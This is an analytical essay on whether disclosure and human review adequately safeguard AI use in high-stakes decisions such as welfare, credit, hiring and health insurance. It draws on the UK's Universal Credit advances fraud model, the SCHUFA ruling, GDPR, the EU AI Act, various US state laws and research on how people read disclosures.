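# Are transparency and human review adequate safeguards when AI is used in high-stakes decisions?

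## How AI enters high-stakes decisions, and what the two safeguards are meant to do

A high-stakes decision is one that can seriously affect a person's health, liberty, income, housing, education, legal position or life. Organisations now use AI in many such decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, mentions benefit eligibility, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit approval in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that American states increasingly use AI to run welfare programmes and reduce caseloads, and that advocates see little evidence of safeguards.

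Laws and company policies often permit these uses on two conditions: the organisation discloses that it uses AI, and a person reviews the system's output or makes the final decision. Officials tend to cite the second condition when journalists question them. A British spokesperson told the trade press, "Real people always make the final call," as Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* In *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, Blake quotes a Michigan official as saying that "the eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible". Both statements may be true, but how reassuring they are depends on what happens before and after the person decides.

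### One request for money

Universal Credit, run by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), is Britain's main benefit for people of working age with little or no income. New claimants wait five weeks for their first payment. In the meantime, they can ask for a repayable advance no larger than that payment. In 2024–25 the department paid 1.4 million advances totalling £0.8 billion, or roughly £570 each.

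If a 58-year-old woman loses her job and asks for an advance on her Universal Credit, the benefit system sends her claim data to a machine learning model that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) trained on the outcomes of past requests. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's entry in the government's public register of algorithms, the model estimates the probability that her request is fraudulent. If that probability is below a threshold and no other fraud control stops the request, the system approves the advance automatically, usually on the same day.

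A score above the threshold sends the claimant's request to a DWP employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines it. The employee does not see the score or know that the model referred the case. The department also mixes in a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, so the employee can infer little from a referral alone. These measures guard against automation bias, the tendency to check an automated output less than the evidence warrants. If the employee approves the request, the money typically arrives a day later. If not, the claimant may ask again, and her underlying claim for Universal Credit continues separately.

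DWP's fairness assessment, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), calls this human decision the "ultimate safeguard" and states that the model does no automated decision-making. That is true of refusals, but by the department's own description some requests go through automatically, so "always" is the wrong word. A "human in the loop" is an arrangement in which a decision takes effect only after a person has acted on it, and here that happens on only one branch of the process. There is a decent reason for this, since few people object to being paid promptly.

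The woman learns very little about any of this. DWP's *Personal information charter*, a general privacy notice, tells all claimants that the department may use their data to detect fraud, and it mentions artificial intelligence as one method. The employee who reviews her request does not know that the model flagged it. This protects her from a biased reviewer, but it also means the reviewer cannot explain why her case was sent for review.

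She could look up the register entry. The department published it in December 2025, more than four years after it began using the tool. Trendall counted 17 fields where the department had withheld details, saying they might help fraudsters. One of the withheld details is the number of requests the model scores. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, which draws on internal documents the campaign group obtained, gives a figure of almost a million a year.

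The register entry does say that payment decisions "can be appealed as standard". For most Universal Credit decisions, the standard route is to ask the department for a "mandatory reconsideration" and then appeal to an independent court, the First-tier Tribunal, as CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023) explains. But claimants cannot appeal decisions about advances. The benefit regulations contain a schedule headed *Decisions against which no appeal lies*, and paragraph 14 lists decisions on payments on account, the legal category for advances. *How do I challenge a Universal Credit advance decision?*, by the charity Turn2us, also tells claimants that they can ask the department to reconsider but cannot appeal against a refusal or the amount. The entry is therefore wrong if it means that claimants can take these decisions to the tribunal.

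### The parties, and three ways a system takes part

The woman is the affected person, the person the decision is about. The employee is the reviewer, who checks the system's output and approves, changes or rejects it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, and the developer is whoever built it. DWP is both, since it lists no outside supplier for this model. Nevada, by contrast, paid about $1 million for a product from the software company SAS that scores food aid cases for likely errors. When the deployer and developer are separate, the people who understand the system best may never deal with a claimant.

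AI systems take part in decisions in three ways. Some supply information, like Michigan's MiCARA tool, which points caseworkers to possible inconsistencies in a food aid file before they approve it. Some make recommendations, like HART, which police in Durham, England, used to sort suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending before officers chose between custody and rehabilitation. Others make the decision themselves, as when an advance goes out with no employee involved.

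The line between automated and human decisions is less clear than it looks. EDPS argues that if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person is formally responsible. The advances model also blurs the line, because it determines who faces a check even though it gives the employee no information or recommendation. DWP is now trying out that kind of selection on a wider group. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) describes a trial in which a model picks existing claims for review and staff make all the decisions. Being picked is a burden on claimants even when the review ends well, and the article reports worries about this stress as well as about bias and transparency.

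### Two kinds of mistake

The department can refuse an honest request, which leaves the woman without money in the weeks when she has the least, or it can pay a dishonest one, which costs each taxpayer almost nothing. Other settings distribute the harm differently. A court harms a defendant by wrongly detaining them, but may harm a stranger if it wrongly releases them.

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a system decides well, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose an agency thinks refusing an honest person is four times as bad as paying a dishonest one, and let *p* be the probability of fraud. The expected harm is 4(1 − *p*) from refusing and *p* from paying, so the agency should refuse only when *p* is above 0.8. An agency that weighs the mistakes equally would refuse whenever *p* is above 0.5. With the same model and data, the two agencies could leave very different numbers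 of people without money. Anyone who sets a threshold is choosing how to weigh the mistakes, whether or not they write the weights down.

At DWP, employees check requests that cross the threshold, which typically delays an honest claimant who passes by one day. That makes a lower threshold easier to defend, provided the employees get their refusals right. We can't tell whether they do from the department's statistics, because the department counts a referral as correct whenever the employee declined the request, even if the claimant was honest. The department also uses past outcomes as training data, so wrongful refusals could influence the model when it is retrained.

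Even on that generous measure, the model does worse for some groups. Claimants aged 55 to 65, the group that includes our 58-year-old, were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal. DWP acknowledged that the model was not working as well as it would expect and said it would retrain the model.

American food aid is unusual in that officials measure the two mistakes separately. The payment error rate for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) covers overpayments and underpayments to households that receive benefits. USDA (2026), the federal agriculture department, put it at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025. Another measure covers households that a state turns away or cuts off. In fiscal year 2023, 17% of denials, terminations and suspensions were inaccurate, and 44.5% had some fault when late or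 unclear notices are also counted, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) put the combined rate at 43.81% for the following year, with South Dakota at 7% and Georgia at 82%.

Under a new federal law, states will be charged based only on their payment error rate. Those at or above 6% must cover 5% to 15% of their benefits, in most cases from October 2027. A state could therefore lower its rate while eligible families go hungry, as one finance writer pointed out to Blake. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the civil liberties group has the same worry about AI in a system with "incentives to deny the benefits in error". Michigan's earlier unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, wrongly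 accused about 40,000 people in two years. When the state reviewed 22,000 fraud findings, 93% turned out to involve no fraud.

### What defenders expect of disclosure and review

One argument for disclosure is that people cannot object to something they do not know about. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, told Trendall that people need to know when automated tools play a part in decisions about them "in order to be able to exercise your rights". Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the parliamentary committee that examines public spending, argues more broadly that the public will not trust these tools without openness, and that the government will fail with them without that trust.

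Disclosure also lets outsiders hold an organisation to account, as the advances model shows in a small way. In a December 2025 letter to MPs, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, DWP's most senior civil servant, Peter Schofield (2025), wrote that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. Nobody outside government had seen such figures before, and Selman promptly asked whether the tool was proportionate to its results.

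Some disclosure goes only to a watchdog. The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, saw classified material about the model during its inquiries. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it reported that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that the safeguards are effective. DWP's own assessment found that non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred. This is compatible with the IMA's first finding, because a model can single out a group through other characteristics that its members tend to share. Once referred, the two groups were about equally likely to be refused, so the share of applicants who were checked and then paid was more than twice as high among non-UK nationals.

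Human review is meant to serve more purposes than transparency. Green (2022) criticizes human oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, but explains their aims fairly. Officials who apply policy to individuals are supposed to treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances, and these aims are in tension. The algorithm is meant to provide consistency, while the human reviewer is supposed to catch its errors and biases and use discretion where the rules fit badly. In theory, this gives governments both consistency and flexibility. EDPS gives the example of a welfare system, which should refer a case to a human when income records don't match what the claimant declared or when the claimant has undocumented hardship.

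Human reviewers are meant to do more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) also list roles in keeping a system resilient, justifying its decisions, protecting dignity and bearing accountability. Someone should be answerable for the outcome, and a person in trouble should be able to deal with another person. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) note in *Humans in the loop* that a reviewer's ability to do all this depends on practical matters such as the options, data and time available.

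### What would count as adequate

With so many purposes in play, "adequate" needs four separate tests.

1. Fewer wrong outcomes. The safeguard should reduce wrongful refusals and wrongful grants, with some honest statement of how the organisation weighs one against the other.
2. A real chance to contest. The affected person should learn of the decision and the grounds for it in time, and be able to reach somebody with the power to change it.
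3. Clear responsibility. An identifiable person or body should answer for the decision and have had actual control over it.
4. Respect for the affected person. The organisation should treat her as someone whose circumstances and account of them matter, even where this would not alter the result.

A process can pass one test and fail another. The advances model does fairly well at keeping the reviewer's judgement independent of the score, which should help with the first test, though the published figures are not enough to confirm this. It does badly on the second test. On the third, the employee makes the decision but did not choose the threshold or the training data, so someone more senior has to be responsible for those. A hearing that never changes an outcome might satisfy the fourth test without helping with the first.

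Each test also needs a baseline. One option is a person working without AI, which can be a low standard. If 17% of adverse SNAP decisions are wrong across ordinary state administration, a flawed tool might still be an improvement. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms predict more accurately and consistently than public servants, but notes that many of the tools governments use have high error rates. The right baseline for judging a reviewer is the AI system alone, because a reviewer who introduces as many errors as they correct does not improve accuracy.

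The last comparison is with not deploying the model at all. DWP rejects doing nothing about fraud, and argues that checking everyone would be slow and inefficient. It used to come close to that by requiring all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. It also reports that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as effectively as a random sample of requests. That is a weak test, and it doesn't show whether experienced caseworkers or a few simple rules would choose as well. Dropping the model also wouldn't mean dropping every control. The department's estimate of advances fraud has fallen from at least £100 million over 18 months, before the new controls, to between zero and £60 million in 2024–25. Schofield credits the controls as a whole with far more of that fall than the model's £5 million.

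Critics doubt that either safeguard works as its defenders hope. They argue that disclosures can be unreadable or reach people who cannot act on them, and that reviewers often cannot do the checks the rules require. If the critics are right, the two safeguards mainly make a faulty system look acceptable, and the employee who approved its mistakes takes the blame for them.

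## What current laws require

Almost every law on AI in high-stakes decisions puts a person somewhere in the process, but the laws differ on where that person belongs and what they must be able to do. Green collected 41 documents from around the world, including statutes, bills, official guidance and two American court rulings, and grouped them by the phrase each one relied on. Twenty, all statutes or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress human discretion, meaning that the official may depart from the algorithm's recommendation. Most of those concern American tools that score criminal defendants or reports of child neglect. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, because their drafters saw that a person can be involved without contributing anything useful.

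Legislators have written many laws since 2022, and many of them use the word "meaningful". The newer laws still fit the groups fairly well, though some now belong in more than one.

### Limits on "solely" automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

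Rules like Article 22 are weak because they cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. As Green points out, they have no effect on many of the uses that people protest about, because in courts and child welfare offices an official normally makes the final decision already. Such rules may also encourage an organisation to add a reviewer who approves everything, since on a literal reading any human involvement is enough to avoid them. European data protection regulators tried to prevent this with guidance that oversight must be more than a "token gesture".

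In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. One lender turned down an applicant, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA supplied the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the weighting as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

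The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan almost every time the score was too low. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could then ask the bank how the score came about, but the bank would not know, and SCHUFA, which would know, would have no obligations to OQ under Article 22.

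Under SCHUFA, a credit score can be the decision in law even if a bank employee signs every refusal, provided the bank relies strongly on the score. It is unclear how strong that reliance must be. A bank that refuses 98% of applicants below a certain score looks much like the banks in the case. A bank that refuses 60% of them is harder to judge, because the refusal rate alone doesn't show whether staff are examining each file properly or a second automated rule is approving some applicants. SCHUFA also involved two separate organisations, so the Court did not have to consider an agency that both scores people and decides their cases.

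Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. For most kinds of data, an organisation may now make significant decisions with no human involved, but it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

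The same act makes it harder for organisations to avoid those duties by using a token reviewer. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but it told organisations to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. It also gave ministers the power to decide by regulation whether human involvement in particular kinds of case counts as meaningful.

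The change probably does little for the 58-year-old woman who asked for an advance on her Universal Credit. If DWP refuses her, an employee who has not seen the model's score makes that decision, which looks like meaningful human involvement on almost any reading. The new rights to information and human intervention would then not apply. Oddly, when a law covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, better human review can reduce what the organisation has to tell the affected person about the machine.

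### A person to turn to afterwards

Twelve of the laws and bills in Green's survey give people a right to human intervention after a solely automated decision. Organisations spend little on this, because most people never ask for it. The person whom the decision has already harmed has to make the request, and may not know about the right or be able to wait for the answer.

Colorado applied this approach to a wider set of decisions. Its 2024 AI act covered systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar matters, whether or not a person signed off on the decision. After an adverse decision, the deployer would have had to give reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the act's start to June 2026, then replaced the act in May 2026. The replacement,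 SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027. It drops much of the original's risk management and keeps a right to human review, but only to the extent commercially reasonable. A deployer that rejects thousands of applicants could easily argue that reviewing every rejection is not commercially reasonable.

### Leaving the decision to a professional

Laws that stress discretion accept that the algorithm will influence the decision and rely on the official to give it the right weight. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin took this view when they allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing. The Wisconsin judges acknowledged that COMPAS, the tool in their case, was imperfect, and told trial courts to use discretion with each defendant's score. Canada's directive for federal agencies is more specific about timing. For high-impact decisions, it requires human intervention at defined points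 and a final decision made by a human.

American states have applied the same idea to health insurers, which use software to help judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Any AI tool the insurer uses must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on data about groups.

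Two more of these laws took effect in 2026. Nebraska's, in force since January, prohibits an insurer's reviewers from using AI as the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary, and requires disclosure that they use it. This wording has the same problem as "solely", since a doctor who glances at the AI's output before agreeing with it has arguably supplied a second basis. Arizona's law, in force since July, is stricter. It requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A doctor who signs denials in batches could hardly meet these requirements.

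In 2025, Texas went beyond requiring human review. It barred insurers and the firms that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part, though they may still use one for administrative support and fraud detection. A legislature that doubts a doctor's sign-off is an adequate safeguard can therefore keep automated systems out of refusals altogether.

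### What the EU's AI Act asks of developers and deployers

The most detailed rules on human oversight are in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, asylum and the courts. The act divides responsibility for oversight between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer.

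Article 13 concerns what the provider must tell the deployer. The provider has to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply clear and complete instructions. These must cover:

- the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may create risks;
- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people;
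- what input data it needs and how to interpret its output;
- the measures for human oversight, including any technical aids to interpretation;
- the maintenance it needs and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs.

The instructions required by Article 13 are meant to tell an agency buying a fraud model, for example, that the model does worse on older claimants before the agency sends staff to review the referrals. Article 13 does not give an affected person a right to these instructions.

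Article 14 concerns the reviewer, or more exactly anyone who oversees the system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, part of the act's preamble, the provider should identify suitable oversight measures before the system goes on the market. The provider can build them into the system, or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

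1. understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong;
2. stay aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Most of these requirements describe what reviewers must be able to do. A reviewer who could override the system but never does may therefore comply, and the act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Whether reviewers stay aware of automation bias is especially hard to inspect. The article is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the EU or a member state can waive this requirement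 for police, border and asylum work where it considers it disproportionate.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. They must monitor the system, suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and generally keep the logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Deployers must inform people when a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them, and a separate article gives some of those people a right to an explanation. The "necessary support" for overseers could well include enough time to read a file, but the act does not mention time, and deployers can organise their own staff as they choose.

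None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by the European Parliament's research service.

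Under the European Union's amended rules, a high-risk system already on the market before the new date is generally exempt from the AI Act until its developer significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender could therefore keep using an existing credit model for years without meeting Articles 13, 14 or 26, though the GDPR would still apply.

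The AI Act's duty to tell users that they are interacting with an AI system kept its original date of August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their benefit claim falls under Article 26, so it is delayed until December 2027.

### Can a reviewer take a system out of the rules?

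Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A system is high-risk because of its intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a commentary for lawyers, says in a heading that there is "NO human-in-the-loop exemption". DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* applies the point to employment, where a system whose output heavily influences who advances may be high-risk even though a manager formally makes the final decision.

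Human involvement can still affect whether a system is exempt. The act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or that polish work a person has already finished, and how people use a system can help to prove that it qualifies. Another exemption covers systems that compare completed human decisions with past patterns, provided nobody replaces the original assessment without "proper human review". The European Commission interprets "proper" as meaningful and comprehensive, which means the reviewer must consider the system's result together with everything the original decision-maker considered. No exemption covers systems that profile people, so most tools that score individuals do not qualify.

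Human review does not affect whether a system is high-risk, whether or not the reviewer can change the output. The reviewer's authority does matter for compliance, because Article 14 requires overseers who can disregard or reverse the output. A deployer that uses a high-risk system with a powerless reviewer would therefore be breaking the rules. The guidelines are a non-binding draft on classification, and the European Commission plans separate guidance on the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Under the 2026 amendments, that guidance must also cover deployers' duties in Article 26.

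California's approach is almost the reverse. Its privacy regulator completed rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in September 2025, and businesses that use such technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but only where the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A business stays outside them if a human is involved, which means that the person must:

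- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A business that cannot meet this definition must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how it was used, and in many cases let them opt out. The business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

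California's definition of human involvement is better than most. It excludes employees who cannot interpret the score, who look at nothing else, or whose managers forbid them to change the decision. But a business that meets the definition doesn't have to give the affected person any of those notices or explanations under these rules, so companies have a reason to claim human involvement, and a regulator has to find out whether the claim is true. In the EU, the same claim would not help the company under the AI Act, but it might under Article 22 of the GDPR. The British act works similarly to California's rules but defines human involvement much more vaguely.

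### Open standards or fixed rules

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes in advance what someone must do, such as having two people check a biometric match. A standard states an aim, such as "meaningful human involvement", and what it requires depends on the circumstances.

There is a good case for general standards over detailed rules. A judge setting bail, a radiologist reading a scan and a clerk checking a benefit claim need different information and different amounts of time. A law requiring ten minutes per case would waste the clerk's time on simple claims and might give the judge far too little. Detailed rules also become outdated, since a rule written for a system that produces a single risk score may make little sense for one that drafts the whole decision. And a fixed minimum easily becomes the maximum, because managers have little reason to allow more time than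 the law requires.

The EU's recent experience somewhat supports this argument. The AI Act relies on technical standards for its detail, and the standards bodies missed two deadlines for them. The EU also softened the act's duty to train staff about AI, arguing that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms. Green, a severe critic of these policies, accepts that a standard whose meaning depends on context can be appropriate in general.

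Critics argue that until a court or regulator intervenes, the deployer decides what "meaningful" means and also pays for the reviewer's time. Affected people can rarely see enough to object. Courts are also slow. The SCHUFA judgment came more than five years after Article 22 began to apply, and it still did not settle what "strongly" means. Green makes a more basic criticism of policies that demand meaningful oversight. They typically call for a reviewer who can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and does not depend on it, but according to Green, none offers a standard for telling whether a particular arrangement qualifies. Green adds that a definition is useful only if at least some of its components improve decisions.

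Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition defines meaningful human review as review by trained people with authority to alter the decision. This definition and California's weaken the case for leaving human review entirely undefined. Neither contains a number that could become outdated, and both would apply as sensibly to a loan as to a medical claim. Differences in context are a persuasive argument against a national figure for minutes per case, but a much weaker one against requiring each deployer to set a figure, record its reasons and show that reviewers actually get the time.

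The table compares what the laws themselves specify about the reviewer, though general employment law may add some protection. Colorado's 2024 act would have had an entry only for the timing of review.

| Law and status | When review happens | Authority | Training or competence | Time per case | Incentives | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (in force) | On request, after some automated decisions | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
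| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (these articles in force since February 2026) | On request, after a solely automated significant decision | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | During use; before action on a biometric match | Yes | Yes | Not specified, beyond "necessary support" | Not specified | Only for people who report breaches |
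| California privacy rules (compliance from January 2027) | Before the decision, or on appeal | Yes | Must know how to interpret the output | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| California health insurance law (in force since January 2025) | Before care is denied, delayed or changed | Yes, for a licensed clinician | Licence and relevant clinical competence | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
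| Arizona health insurance law (in force since July 2026) | Before a denial | Yes, with independent judgement | Must be a medical director | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

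## Disclosure: when published information protects people and when it does not

Many of the laws described so far also require organisations to disclose information about their AI. Disclosure here covers notices, documentation, register entries and audits about a system or its use. It does not include explanations of why a system produced a particular output in one person's case, which have separate problems.

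### Four kinds of disclosure and their readers

A notice tells affected people that an organisation uses AI on people in their position, as DWP's privacy charter does, and sometimes what they can do about it. Because they know their own circumstances, they may realise that their file contains the wrong rent or leaves out an illness. However, they cannot tell from a notice whether the system treats older claimants worse than younger ones.

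Developers give technical documentation, such as the AI Act's instructions for use, mainly to deployers and to regulators who ask for it. Deployers can use it to decide whether to buy a system and where to set a threshold, but people affected by the system's decisions rarely see it.

Public registers list and briefly describe the systems that organisations use. Few claimants will ever open one, but journalists, campaigners, researchers and members of parliament do, mostly to learn which systems exist and what to ask about next.

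A published audit reports how a system performed when tested, preferably by someone independent. A good audit can be very useful to statisticians, discrimination lawyers, regulators and prospective customers, but a job applicant may not understand the ratios in it.

### Six steps from publication to protection

Whatever its form, a disclosure protects someone only if it gets through six steps.

1. Published. The organisation releases the information. It may decide that the duty doesn't cover its system, or keep back the awkward parts.
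2. Found. The right reader comes across it in time. A warning about older claimants that goes only to the deployer has the wrong addressee if the claimant is the one who needs it.
3. Read. The reader gets through it, which becomes less likely the more of it there is.
4. Understood. She learns something definite. "We may use automated tools to help prevent fraud" is easy to read and tells her almost nothing.
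5. Acted on. She has something to do with what she has learned, such as correcting a record, appealing, suing or going elsewhere.
6. Answered. Somebody with the power to change the outcome has to respond. If nobody has that duty, a well-founded objection can sit in an inbox.

If four in five people got through each of the six steps, only about a quarter would get through all of them (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). If nobody gets through one of the steps, improving the other five does not help.

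### What gets published, and who can find it

Britain's register shows how hard it is even to check the first step. The government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template and public repository for describing algorithmic tools, in November 2021, and for three years departments published very few records. In late 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, admitted that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent", in remarks quoted in Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government?*

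Public bodies then published records faster. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 36 new ones in a few months. The register held 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Tesseract Academy's undated *Algorithmic transparency corpus* has 136 records from 73 public bodies.

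The government had also promised to publish records for all the relevant tools in its departments by the end of 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that it did. DWP's entry on the advances model appeared in December. But the promise covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and it left out the public bodies attached to those departments. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, most of the wider public sector is only encouraged to take part, and organisations can withhold details that might prejudice law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game the system.

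Some entries cover tools that make no decisions about people, such as the supercomputer used for weather forecasts. No one knows how many tools are missing. New York City's list has a similar weakness because it relies on agencies to report their own tools (City & State, 2026).

Employers in New York City seem to face a much stricter duty. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, forbids them to use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested those tools for bias within the past year. Employers must post the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the "impact ratio" for Black applicants is 30/50, or 0.6. By an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls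 for a closer look.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law by having 155 students look for these documents in the autumn of 2023. The students searched 391 employers' websites as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each, and the researchers verified what the students found. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

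The rest may still have been complying with the law. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, some of them may use no such tools, and the students could not see notices that an employer sends only after someone applies. The more serious problem is the law's scope. It covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on the output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

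Outsiders can't check such a reply. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

The audits that did appear had suspiciously good results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Most of the tools may be fair, but employers may also be withholding bad results. Auditors told a companion research team that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. An employer's lawyer might well recommend withholding a bad audit. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a bad ratio could be evidence in a far more expensive discrimination suit.

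Published documents were also hard to find. The city set up no central repository, so employers put them in page footers, careers FAQs and drop-down menus, among diversity statements and privacy notices. The students had an hour's training and knew exactly what they were looking for, but they often ran out of time after clicking through 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit.

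### Reading and understanding

Privacy notices provide the best evidence about reading disclosures, because companies have published them for so long. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long Americans would need to read the policies they encountered online. A typical policy took about ten minutes to read, and a typical internet user visited about 1,460 different sites a year. Reading each site's policy once would have taken 244 hours, or six full working weeks.

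Few people read the terms that companies disclose online. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked the browsing of about 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those left too soon to have read much of it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses in the terms of service that would have passed their data to employers and taken their first-born child as payment.

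None of these people had much at stake, as far as they knew. Someone who has just received a letter about her benefits will probably read it more carefully, so the software shoppers' behaviour is a poor guide to how people read notices about a particular decision. It is a better guide to how they read general notices like DWP's charter, which claimants receive before anything has gone wrong and which cover every use the department might make of their data.

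Reading a disclosure doesn't help people if it is obscure. According to Wright and colleagues, none of the New York audits contained enough explanation for a job seeker to decide whether to apply. Most were PDFs of tables with a few lines of text. Only three of the notices mentioned the kinds of data the tool collected and used. One employer published its audit beneath a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law did not cover the tool at all.

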